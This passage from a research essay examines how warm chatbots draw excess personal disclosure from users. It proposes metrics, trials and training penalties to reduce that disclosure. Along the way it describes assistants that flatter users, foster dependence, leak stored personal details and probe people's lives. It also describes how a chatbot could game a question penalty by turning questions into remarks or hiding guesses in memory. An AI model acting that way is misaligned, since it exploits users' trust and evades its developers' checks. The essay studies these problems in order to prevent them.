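| Neutral chatbot, 100 tenants | 50 | 30 | 2.7 |

The elicited excess is 3.4 − 2.7 = 0.7. About four-fifths of what the warm chatbot's users disclosed unnecessarily would have come out anyway.

If the neutral chatbot's users had instead averaged 0.4, the elicited excess would be 3.0, and the warm chatbot would have caused nearly all the excess. Its *U* and *E* would be the same in both cases. Only Δ separates what the chatbot elicited from what users volunteered, because only Δ includes an estimate of what people would have said to a chatbot that did not draw them out.

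*U* can mislead in both directions. A chatbot might end every reply with a needless question that everyone ignores, which gives a high *U* and a Δ of zero. Another might ask nothing but remark that many single parents dread the winter bills. Its *U* would be zero, but its Δ could be large. *U* is still useful because a developer can calculate it from transcripts without running an experiment.

Researchers should also calculate Δ separately for groups such as lonely users, because an average across all users can hide the fact that a chatbot presses only a few of them for personal information.

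### The missing trial

A positive Δ means that an assistant elicits excess disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the assistant's warmth or its questions cause it. A two-by-two trial could separate the two effects. Researchers would randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral chatbot, and half of each group would get a version that asks personal questions the task doesn't require. All four versions would ask the questions needed for the task.

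Nobody seems to have run this trial. Zhan and colleagues came close, but they had no warm chatbot that left people's private lives alone.

Other experiments have varied tone but had the chatbot ask questions in every version. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, gave 158 people a warm or a factual chatbot that asked either small-talk questions or deep ones. The deeper questions increased disclosure. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that the warm tone mattered most for how close people felt to the chatbot. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) describes a chatbot that presented itself as either a friendly stranger or a familiar companion and asked for either facts or feelings.

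In a bachelor's thesis, *The Impact of Empathetic Language on Willingness to Disclose*, Sadoukri (2025) asked 114 people to rate how willing they were to answer a chatbot's questions about their mental health. People noticed when the chatbot was empathetic but were no more willing to answer. The study had fewer participants than planned and measured only willingness, not actual disclosure, so it is weak evidence that tone makes no difference.

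The table shows five results the two-by-two trial could have, with invented averages for *E*.

| Result | Neutral, not asking | Warm, not asking | Neutral, asking | Warm, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions matter | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Only warmth matters | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Each adds something | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Warmth makes questions work better | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Warmth makes questions work worse | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

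If only a chatbot's questions increase disclosure, developers can keep it friendly and remove the needless questions. If only its warmth does, removing questions wouldn't reduce disclosure, and developers would have to choose between a pleasant manner and less disclosure. If each increases disclosure on its own, developers can reduce disclosure by changing either.

The fourth result would mean that a warm chatbot is harmless until it starts asking questions, so an audit would have to focus on what it asks. The fifth would fit Zhan's totals, in which the friendly chatbot obtained fewer details than the blunt ones. It would suggest that friendliness doesn't increase how much people disclose, though it could still make them more honest or less careful.

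The versions that ask questions should ask the same ones at the same points in the conversation. Otherwise, people might reveal more to the warm version because it asks better questions. The researchers also have to decide in advance whether "I'm here if you want to talk" counts as asking.

The trial would need about 350 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in *E* of 0.3 standard deviations due to warmth. To detect an equally large change in how well questions work, it would need about 1,400, because researchers would be comparing two differences instead of two averages.

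### Truth and regret

People sometimes invent answers, so the trial should count true and false details separately. Otherwise, a made-up income would raise *E* as much as a real one, even though it reveals little about the tenant.

Zhan and colleagues checked people's answers against records that covered only age, gender, country, employment, student status and ethnicity. Among people who said they had told the truth, the researchers could check 20, and the details matched for 17, so self-reports are useful but not perfect. The records couldn't confirm a break-up or an income. A new trial could ask about such facts in a separate survey weeks earlier, with permission to compare the answers.

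Researchers should also ask about regret, perhaps a week after the conversation. Participants could first list from memory what they told the chatbot, then read the transcript and mark anything they wish they had kept to themselves. Comparing the list with the transcript would show whether warmth makes people less aware of what they disclose. Researchers could then explain who might see the information and ask about regret again, because people may regret a disclosure only when they learn where it goes.

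If a warm chatbot increased excess disclosure but not regret, its users might simply have enjoyed talking, and the case for changing it would be weaker. If people disclosed the same amount to both chatbots but regretted more of what they told the warm one, Δ alone would not show the problem.

### Counting disclosures by machine

Reading hundreds of conversations by hand is slow, so Zhan and colleagues used NuExtract, a language model that extracts facts from text. To check it, one of the researchers coded 60 conversations, containing 1,612 turns, by hand. NuExtract's output matched the researcher's coding with a kappa of 0.818, compared with 0.32 for Microsoft's Presidio, an older tool.

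Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that 10 of 100 messages contain personal details. A tool that never flags any would agree with a human coder on the other 90 messages, but its kappa would be 0. A tool that flagged 10 messages and was right about 8 would agree with the coder on 96. They would agree on 82 by chance, so the tool's kappa would be (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.78.

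NuExtract's score is high enough for comparing groups, which was all Zhan and colleagues wanted it for. But they checked it against only one person's judgement, and kappa doesn't show which details a tool misses. If NuExtract recognised "I'm 34" more reliably than a long story about a disapproving mother, it would undercount what people told the friendly chatbot. Researchers can check for this by calculating kappa separately for each chatbot.

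A yes-or-no count also gives a hint the same weight as a full disclosure. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, had language models label whether a message gave an exact value, a range or only a clue. For the tenant's income, these might be "£1,700 a month", "under £2,000" and "money is tight". A measure of excess could weight each level differently.

### Do simulated users disclose as people do?

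A developer can test an assistant on thousands of *simulated users*, which are language models playing people. This is cheap, and no real person has to reveal anything. The developer can also test two assistants with exactly the same simulated user, whereas a real person would remember the first conversation during the second.

*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could predict the privacy choices of 1,000 people from five earlier studies. The models received information such as a person's demographics, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, then predicted that person's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, so this is better than guessing but poor for predicting individuals. Larger models and more reasoning barely helped,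 and people with a lot of chatbot experience were the hardest to predict.

These were questionnaire answers, and a live conversation could be easier or harder to simulate. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users often write too much and are too polite. Both could inflate disclosure, since a polite user answers questions that a real person would ignore. Comparing two assistants removes some of this error, but not if the simulated user is more obliging towards the warmer one.

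Simulated users can also seem human without behaving like real users. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, asked people to rate how human each side of a conversation seemed. The simulated user scored 4.46 out of 5 and the chatbots 3.47. These ratings are weak evidence of whether the simulated user would mention a break-up as readily as a real person.

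For now, simulated users are better suited to measuring *U*, which depends mainly on what the assistant asks. A developer could use them to find versions of an assistant that may elicit too much, then estimate Δ for those versions with real people.

### When fewer questions produce more disclosure

Kaneko and colleagues tested whether an assistant's memory changes what users disclose. They created 300 simulated users and gave each one 24 attributes of a real respondent to a US census survey, such as age, income and marital status. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant that could consult its notes on earlier conversations, and 80 with an assistant that could not. Users made the same requests to both assistants, and neither assistant had instructions to collect information. The researchers repeated this with four models, including two versions of GPT-5.6.

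| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an open question about an attribute | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Replies that brought up an attribute from an earlier conversation | 38.1% | 0% |
| Opening messages in which users stated an attribute | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Later messages in which users stated an attribute | 18.5% | 12.1% |

The assistant with memory asked fewer open questions, yet its users disclosed more. They did so only after it had replied, so their initial requests can't explain the difference. The assistant often assumed something about the user, who then confirmed it or didn't correct it. If it told the tenant that a stew was ideal for cooking for two, the tenant might reply that it was just the two of them now. A count of open questions would not include the assistant's remark about the stew.

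The effect also built up. When the researchers removed every mention of some attributes from the assistant's replies for ten conversations, first disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as the effect of single replies predicted. Each mention therefore seems to make further mentions, and the disclosures that follow them, more likely.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, but the researchers also ran a pilot with eight people. Although participants were told not to state their attributes, the model first worked out more of them for every participant when memory was on.

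*HUSH-Bench* (2026) offers a way to score such remarks. Its rubric marks replies that use something from a person's history, as in "Given your hospitalization", when the current message neither contains nor asks for it. Ordinary sympathy doesn't count. Researchers could report the rate of these remarks alongside *U*.

### What a model can work out

A list of stated facts also leaves out what a model can infer. Kaneko and colleagues therefore gave a model the full record of each user's conversations and had it guess all 24 attributes. By the later conversations, records from assistants with memory revealed more than records from assistants without it, for all four models. More capable models inferred more from the same records, so a transcript that seems safe today may reveal more to a later model.

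A user's refusal to discuss a topic adds nothing to *E*, but it can still reveal something about them or lead the model to a wrong inference. When simulated users avoided stating their attributes and declined to discuss health insurance, the model's next guess shifted towards their being uninsured. Its guesses became more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones, and the two changes differed by 33 percentage points. The difference was 30 points for citizenship and 21 for disability.

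*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that this kind of leakage can accumulate over repeated use, and that removing identifying details doesn't fully prevent it. An assistant can also reveal information about its user to other people. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether the messages that personalised assistants write contain clues from which recipients could infer something sensitive.

Researchers could include inference in elicited excess by giving a model the transcripts from both assistants and comparing how much it correctly infers from each. They would have to avoid counting the same information twice, since a person's own income is a good clue to their household income. Kaneko and colleagues gave lower weights to attributes that overlap like this.

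### What existing tests measure

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested whether models encourage people to treat them as companions. Three language models generated 368 test messages, based on behaviour that the researchers had found in Reddit posts about bonds with AI, and another model labelled the replies. The label closest to *U* covers keeping a conversation going beyond what the person needs to know, including by asking follow-up questions. But each test is a single message and a single reply, so it doesn't include a user's answer to any follow-up question. The messages are also deliberately emotional, and a model that asks a lonely person how they are feeling may not ask the same question of a tenant who wants a letter written.

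All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, and were less likely to set boundaries when users seemed more vulnerable. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

AnthroBench, a test by Ibrahim and colleagues, uses whole conversations. A simulated user exchanges five messages with a chatbot, and three other models check for human-like behaviour such as empathy, validation or claims to have a body. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test of single replies would often miss them.

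The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many or few of these behaviours. People rated the first version more human-like (4 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale). The researchers did not report how much each group disclosed. If they still have the conversations, they could count the personal details in them, which would be much cheaper than a new trial.

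ELEPHANT measures *social sycophancy*, the tendency to protect a person's self-image too much. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' advice with human advice on the same personal problems. The models gave emotional validation in 76% of replies and the humans in 22%. The researchers also found that human preference datasets used for training reward such behaviour, which supports the idea that training encourages validation. ELEPHANT now covers validation, indirectness, accepting the user's framing, and moral judgements (*Sweet Talkers*, 2026), but it does not cover what people say next.

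Testers should also use the same product as the public. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares results on the ELEPHANT benchmark from chatbots' ordinary interfaces with results from the interface that programmers use. Researchers usually find the programmers' interface more convenient, but few members of the public will ever use it.

Privacy tests based on contextual integrity, such as ConfAIde and CIMemories, examine whether a model judges privacy sensibly or shares what it already knows appropriately. An assistant could pass by keeping the tenant's break-up from the landlord, even if it had no good reason to ask about it. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* tests for unnecessary requests, but only on a phone, not in conversation. It also checks whether an agent gives a phone number again in a needless "Priority Scheduling" box.

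### How models respond as people open up and draw back

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model replies differently to the same message depending on what the user revealed earlier. It divided disclosure into four levels, based on social penetration theory.

| Level | What the user reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public facts | Is looking at sketches for a new device |
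| 2 | Preferences and facts about oneself | Loves being able to hold a prototype |
| 3 | Personal meaning | Wants a senior job, but isn't sure why |
| 4 | Emotional vulnerability | Feels like a fraud before sending work |

A language model played the users, following a set pattern of disclosure levels for each one. For instance, some users opened up gradually, while others stayed at level 4 throughout. Software checked the depth of each personal message and had the model rewrite it if necessary. The researchers then added the same final message to conversations with different histories and scored the replies for 26 behaviours from INTIMA, AnthroBench and ELEPHANT. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

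The conversation history made a detectable difference in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%). It most often affected whether the model accepted the user's account. In one case, a user wrote about concentrating on work and climbing. After a conversation that had deepened gradually, the model called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". After one that had been deep throughout, it described the same behaviour as a "shield" against what the user was really feeling.

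The effects seemed to vary with the total amount of deep disclosure. When the researchers changed both how deep the conversation was and how long it stayed deep, they found differences in 85 of 416 comparisons (20.4%). Changing only the deepest level, its position or the order of the messages made a difference in about 2% of comparisons or fewer. The study can't separate the effects of depth, duration and how recent the disclosures were.

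The effects also outlasted the disclosures. In one pattern, users went from level 1 to level 4 and then sent four more messages at level 1. Of the 38 differences that appeared at the deepest point, 30 were still detectable at the end, with a median of 58% of their original size. One user mentioned panic attacks, then moved on to schedules and a portfolio. When this user later needed to find the instructions for a project, GPT-5.6 Sol gave advice in case the search set off another attack.

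Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters, using an existing collection of emotional support conversations. All eight scored higher than the humans for empathy, validation, agreement and keeping the conversation going. The researchers then examined how these behaviours rose and fell as users revealed more or less. The table shows how many of the eight models clearly differed from the humans in this pattern.

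| Behaviour (test) | User opens up | User draws back | User opens up, then draws back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Agreement (INTIMA) | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Validation (ELEPHANT) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Validation (AnthroBench) | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Seeming human (INTIMA) | 8 | 6 | 7 |

For several behaviours, the gap between models and humans was most consistent when users drew back. The bottom two rows show the opposite. The numbers count how many models differed, not by how much. One human supporter reassured someone anxious about failing a test, then just asked what the score was when the conversation became more factual. In a different conversation, GPT-4.1 answered a remark about a tight budget with practical encouragement, but answered a similar remark with emotional reassurance after the user had revealed something painful.

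These results describe the models' replies, not what users disclose. The simulated users followed their set pattern whatever the reply, so no reply could lead them to reveal more. But people who return to practical matters may be trying to end a personal conversation, and a reply that brings up their panic attacks again makes that harder. Researchers could test whether such replies lead to more disclosure by showing real people the different replies and letting them write the next message.

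## How to train and design assistants that ask for less

A developer who can count an assistant's unneeded questions can train it to ask fewer. It is harder to do this without making the assistant sound cold or ask so few questions that it gives bad advice.

### A price on needless questions

A developer could subtract something from the chatbot's reward in preference training each time it requests personal information it doesn't need:

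*R* = *H* − λ Σ *wᵢqᵢ*

*H* is the predicted helpfulness rating. The sum covers every personal item the task does not need. For each item, *q* is 1 if the reply asks for it and 0 if not, and *w* is a weight for how sensitive it is. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against helpfulness.

The formula penalises the chatbot's requests for personal information rather than users' disclosures of it. If it penalised disclosures, the chatbot would lose reward whenever a tenant mentioned a divorce unprompted, and it might learn to discourage people from talking about their lives at all.

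Suppose three replies contain the same letter to the tenant's landlord. The first is warm and asks whether the tenant has a partner who can help (the break-up, weight 3) and what the household lives on (the income, weight 4). The second is equally warm but asks nothing, and the third is plain. The table shows their rewards, based on invented ratings out of 10.

| Reply | λ = 0 (rating only) | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
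|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, two unneeded questions | 8.2 | 7.85 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Warm, no questions | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Plain, no questions | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The two questions carry a penalty of 7λ, so the reply that asks them scores 8.2 − 7λ. It ties with the plain reply, which scores 7.5, when λ = 0.1, and scores lower at any higher λ. It falls below the warm reply without questions once λ passes about 0.043, because only 0.3 points separate those two before the penalty.

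Training can only reinforce replies that the model produces. If nearly all its warm replies contain needless questions, a penalty above 0.1 for those questions will teach it to write plain replies instead. If it sometimes writes warm replies without needless questions, a smaller penalty is enough, and the model can stay warm.

Each question also has to be labeled as needed or unneeded, probably by another language model if there are thousands of conversations. If that model overestimated what a task needs, as the models that Zhou and colleagues tested mostly did, it would label many unneeded questions as needed, and the chatbot would keep asking them.

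### Teaching the difference without teaching coldness

A developer can also train directly on pairs of replies, marking one of each pair as better. Badly chosen pairs would teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the model that predicts ratings scores replies roughly like this:

score = *a* × warmth + *b* × needless questions

If the better reply is plain and asks nothing, while the worse one is warm and asks two questions, the pair gives no way to tell whether *a* or *b* should fall. Training will probably lower both. If the two replies are equally warm and differ only in the questions, *a* cancels out and only *b* can change. A useful training set would therefore contain pairs like these:

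- a warm reply, preferred to the same reply with a needless personal question added
- a plain reply, preferred to the same reply with that question added
- a reply that asks for something the task needs, preferred to the same reply without the question

The last kind keeps the model from learning that all questions are bad.

Researchers can already change one feature of a reply while keeping the rest the same. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 exchanges from real conversations to make them warmer without changing their content. They checked the warmth of their models' replies with a measure that compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" and "The stranger said". A developer could remove a reply's question while keeping its warmth, then check that both versions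 score about the same on this measure.

Cutting a question from a training example also shortens the reply, so the model might just learn to be brief rather than to ask fewer questions. Replacing the question with a statement of similar length would avoid that. For example, "Are you handling this all alone?" could become "I hope they fix it before the weekend."

### Side effects of training for warmth

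Training on even carefully made pairs can change more about a model than the developer intended. In the published version of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on the warmer replies, then asked them questions with checkable answers on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the question came with a statement that the user was sad.

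The researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so the warm models' extra errors probably came from the warmth rather than the retraining. Simply instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy, not what the models asked or what people told them. But their results give another reason to be careful with sympathetic questions. If a warm chatbot asks how the tenant is coping and the tenant says they feel miserable, the chatbot's next advice may be less reliable than if it hadn't asked.

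Training on matched pairs can also change behavior that the pairs were not meant to change. In the study, the rewritten replies were supposed to differ only in style, yet the models trained on them became less accurate about facts. Similarly, training a model not to ask tenants about their relationships might make it less likely to ask patients about their medicines, even if no training example mentioned medicine. A developer would have to test for that separately.

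### Training models to keep secrets

Researchers have used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach models contextual integrity. This work concerns what an assistant passes on to other people, not what it asks its user, but developers who want assistants to ask for less can learn from its designs and failures.

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one such method, which a dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), sets out in detail. GPT-4 invented situations in which an assistant has to do something like book an event for its user. Each came with some facts that the task required, such as the date and the number of guests, and some that the assistant should keep to itself, such as the user's medical history. The assistant received all of them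 mixed together without labels. Its reward was:

*R* = share of required facts included − share of restricted facts included

An assistant that included all the required facts and half the restricted ones would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One that said nothing would score 0, so an assistant couldn't score well by withholding everything.

After training on 590 examples, a small Qwen model left out every restricted fact in 75.0% of test cases, up from 46.9%. It also included every required fact slightly more often (67.2%, up from 62.5%). The test set had only 73 examples, generated by the same process as the training examples. But the model also improved on a separate test, PrivacyLens, where the share of its helpful replies that leaked something sensitive fell from 52.4% to 33.9%. Instructing the original model to reason about contextual integrity before replying lowered that share only to 45.7%.

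The reward is based on a keyword search, so it is easy to check but crude. A model could avoid the word "diabetes" and still mention insulin.

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, relied on human judgement instead. They had 599 people compare pairs of messages that AI agents had written on a user's behalf. The annotators marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or omitted something useful, said which they preferred, and explained why. During training, a language model used these notes to rank new messages that the model being trained wrote for the same situation. Messages less than half as long as the originals lost up to 4 points, to discourage the model from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing.

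The table compares three ways of rewarding the same small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

| Training reward | Leaked something | Omitted something useful | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Keyword matching, as in Lan and colleagues | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| A model trained to predict annotators' judgements | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| A model that reads annotators' notes on the same situation | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

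The leak rates are high partly because the researchers kept only situations in which models had leaked something. The important comparison is between the rewards in the bottom two rows. Both halved the leaks, but the one in the third row also made the model leave out more of what the task needed. Tamber and colleagues had trained that reward on leaks and overall preferences but not on omissions, because annotators marked too few omissions.

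People also agreed much less about omissions than about leaks, with agreement beyond chance (kappa) of 0.12 compared with 0.56, partly because omissions were rare. They saw only the two messages, not the emails and calendars behind them, so they mostly noticed a missing fact when the other message included it.

Ratings of chatbots' questions are likely to have the same flaw. A rater can easily see that a question about the tenant's income is intrusive, but is less likely to notice that the chatbot should have asked for the date the boiler broke, unless another reply asked for it. A developer who trained on such ratings would probably get a chatbot that asks too little.

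### Training models to ask better questions

Other researchers have studied what assistants ask their users without considering privacy. Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues (2024) had a model question simulated users, each with a life story hidden from the model, before answering their requests. They kept the questions that made a good answer more likely and retrained the model on them. After two rounds, a judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. This method rewards asking for any personal fact that makes the answer fit the user even slightly better.

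Shirley Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for how well the whole conversation was likely to turn out, instead of how good its next reply looked. In a study with 201 people, this raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, which suggests that an assistant can ask good questions without prolonging the conversation.

Either method could include the penalty λ Σ *wᵢqᵢ*. A question would then be worth asking only if it improved the answer by more than the privacy penalty it added. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so there is no direct evidence of how well a model can learn to ask users for less personal information.

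### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", while Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. The published rules set some limits on this friendliness.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to give out private information about people, even if it is available online. A section called "Respect real-world ties" tells it not to encourage users to isolate themselves or rely on it emotionally. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. It accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would approve of it after thinking it over.

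These passages cover what an assistant reveals about people and how attached its users become. An assistant could follow all of them and still ask the tenant about the break-up, because a single sympathetic question reveals nothing to anyone else and creates no dependence. To prevent this, a developer would need a more specific rule, such as having the assistant ask for personal information only when the answer could change the help it gives.

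### How the training could go wrong

A chatbot that loses reward for asking about income could guess it from the tenant's address instead, because the penalty applies only to requests. Zhan and colleagues point out that models can work out further facts even from partial or inaccurate information. The developer could extend the penalty to replies that mention an unneeded guess, but the chatbot could still save a guess to its memory without mentioning it, so the company would have to check the memory as well.

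The chatbot could also turn its questions into remarks. "Are you handling this all alone?" might become "It's so hard to handle this alone", which invites much the same answer. Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users disclosed more to an assistant that asked fewer open questions, so this is a real possibility. Penalising every remark that invites a personal answer would soon make the chatbot cold, because ordinary sympathy invites such answers too. Instead, the developer could have simulated users answer both the remark and a neutral alternative, and penalise only the extra disclosure. This requires more simulation, and the developer would still need to check the results with real users.

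The most dangerous failure is a chatbot that asks too little when someone's health or safety is at stake. Suppose again that 3 in 100 people who ask about ibuprofen take a blood thinner. Asking about it could raise the rating for those three by at most 10 points, however serious the bleeding it prevented, so the average gain would be no more than 0.3 points. If the labelling model wrongly marked the question as needless, with a weight of 5 and λ at 0.2, the penalty would be 1 point, and the chatbot would learn not to ask.

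The weights make this worse because asking someone in despair whether they are thinking of suicide is a request for extremely sensitive information. A mistaken label would therefore bring the heaviest penalty when asking matters most. Developers should exempt such questions from the penalty. They should also work with clinicians to write medical and crisis conversations in which failing to ask is the mistake, and test the chatbot on them.

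Finally, an operator's instructions can override the chatbot's defaults. Some operators, such as an insurer whose chatbot fills in claims, have good reason to ask personal questions. Others want to build profiles, and Zhan's experiment showed how easily a system prompt could get models to help. Training could include both kinds of instruction, rewarding the model when it asks the insurer's questions openly and when it refuses to feign sympathy to find out someone's income. Anthropic's constitution already covers the clearest cases, requiring Claude to refuse to help operators act illegally against users, including by collecting their data without authorisation.

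These measures don't protect people from someone who downloads an open model and retrains it. The same formula would even help that person, because changing its minus sign to a plus would reward the model for asking about the most sensitive things.

### Explaining questions and making them optional

Product design can limit what people disclose even if the model's training fails. Cao and colleagues recommend that when a chatbot needs more context, it should explain why, let the user decline, and offer to continue with a less specific answer. If someone wants comfort, the chatbot should respond to what they have already said instead of probing for the details it would need to give advice. If it is unclear what the person wants, the chatbot should ask whether they would like advice or just someone to listen, a question they can answer while revealing very little. These proposals are based on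 interviews, and Cao and colleagues have not tested them.

In the closest test of explanations, relevant reasons made people slightly more willing to answer Themistocleous and colleagues' questionnaire. A company therefore shouldn't count on explanations to reduce what it collects, though true ones still help people decide whether to answer.

Marking questions as optional might do more. Most people left the optional form in Zhan's study blank, although forms differ from conversations in other ways. For the tenant, the chatbot could write the letter first and then add, "If the cold is affecting anyone's health, mentioning it may speed up the repair. You can add that yourself, tell me, or leave it out."

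Chatbots can also make narrower requests. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* suggests that they ask for specific pieces of information one at a time instead of asking open-ended questions. For a tenant reporting broken heating, "When did the heating fail?" gives less reason to describe personal troubles than "Tell me what's been going on."

### Catching details before they leave the device

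People also overshare with interview chatbots, which researchers use to ask about sensitive topics. *Disclose with Care* (2026) lists the usual protections, such as informed consent, secure storage and strict access controls. Most of these protect information after someone has disclosed it. A warning before the user presses send could help them avoid disclosing it.

A warning is useful only if it appears at the right moment and for the right reason. Zhan and colleagues favour alerts that show users what they are revealing, but note that software, like users, can treat a friendly conversation as a suitable place for sharing personal information.

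*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models protect people from a related danger, rental scams. The models watched conversations about renting a home, most of them scams, and could advise the renter to continue, verify something or stop. The share of scams in which a model stepped in ranged from 0% to 96.3%. Some models gave a warning but misidentified what was wrong. The scams were scripted and human-style, so the results don't show how often a model would notice another chatbot's needless question. Still, a company can't add just any model and assume its warnings will work.

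Software on the user's phone or computer could also remove details before the company receives them. This needs a small, fast model. Zhou and colleagues trained one to compare messages for privacy. It took 0.31 seconds per decision, compared with 6.37 seconds for OpenAI's much larger o3, and agreed with people about as often as o3 did. But knowing which version of a message is more private isn't enough, because the software must also identify which details the assistant needs to answer it.

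For now, it may be better to let users decide what to disclose, with some help. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested Rescriber, a browser extension that finds personal details in a message to a chatbot and offers to replace them or make them vaguer. It helped the 12 people who tested it disclose less, but that is too few people to estimate an effect. Without help, people make predictable mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which people underestimated how much a model could infer and tried to hide details by paraphrasing them, which often doesn't work.

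### Forgetting, and choosing a tone

Limiting a chatbot's memory can stop it from bringing up the break-up again, though not from asking about it in the first place. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study of how models use stored information about a person. As the number of tasks GPT-5 performed rose from 1 to 40, the share of that information it had revealed inappropriately rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. When the researchers ran the same prompt five times, the share reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different details each time. Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve this, since they tended to share either everything or nothing.

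These figures, too, concern what an assistant tells other people. They suggest that a company would do better to store less than to rely on the model to use a large memory discreetly. A company could also add a separate check on what the model sends. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a small module that does this for agents, and reports that testing agents in changing, realistic settings revealed substantially higher risks than fixed tests did.

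One person Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted sympathy from a chatbot while grieving, but didn't always want it when making a quick request in the same chat. The researchers propose letting users keep what they say in one conversation out of others and list topics the chatbot should avoid. They also want companies to delete sensitive conversations after a limited time.

The same interviewees wanted control over the chatbot's tone, and the researchers suggest a slider from no empathy to a lot. ChatGPT already lets users choose a personality, but a tone setting does not by itself limit the chatbot's questions. Cao and colleagues argue that a user who asks for more empathy has not agreed to be asked for increasingly sensitive details. The company should provide separate settings for how kind the chatbot sounds and how much it may ask. If one setting controlled both, lonely people, who may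 well choose the warmest option, would also get the most personal questions.

### Checking other people's chatbots

Anyone can write a system prompt and publish the resulting chatbot on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store. Some of these chatbots can send what users say to outside services. The store had more than three million chatbots when Zhan and colleagues wrote their paper. They call for rigorous audits of such chatbots and cite evidence that OpenAI has struggled to enforce its privacy rules in the store.

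A platform can automatically scan every system prompt for instructions to build a profile of the user, but this scan would miss an innocent-looking prompt that asks the chatbot to be curious. The platform should also test each chatbot with a simulated user who has an ordinary task, and count the questions the chatbot asks that the task doesn't require.

Cao and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether the chatbot asks for personal details when someone only wants comfort, keeps probing after the user declines to say more, or brings up sensitive information from another conversation without permission. Auditors can check the last two only by testing over several turns and sessions.

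### Who would bear the cost

In the invented example, removing the two questions would lower the chatbot's rating by 0.3 points. The company might also lose some minutes of conversation and some information useful for advertising. Some users would have to explain their circumstances again next time, and some lonely people would miss being asked how they are.

A company that acted alone might lose customers to a rival whose chatbot seemed more caring. The race for data that King and colleagues describe adds to the pressure. But the rating might not fall, and a company could easily find out by removing the questions for half its users. If those users were just as satisfied, the company would lose only minutes of use and data, and would have to justify the questions on those grounds.

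Business customers could help change the incentives. A hospital or housing charity that buys a chatbot takes on legal duties for the information the chatbot collects, so every unnecessary detail is a liability. The buyer could write a limit on unnecessary questions into the contract and test whether the chatbot keeps to it before paying.

For chatbots that the public uses directly, an independent body could test every company's product on the same everyday tasks and publish how often each one asks for personal information it doesn't need. It could use simulated users, so it wouldn't have to read anyone's real conversations. A company whose chatbot improved would compare better with its rivals, which would help make up for any engagement it lost. The body would have to repeat the tests after each major update and keep some of the tasks secret, or companies could train their chatbots to pass.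 It would also have to count the necessary questions that each chatbot failed to ask, because otherwise a chatbot could get the best score by asking nothing.
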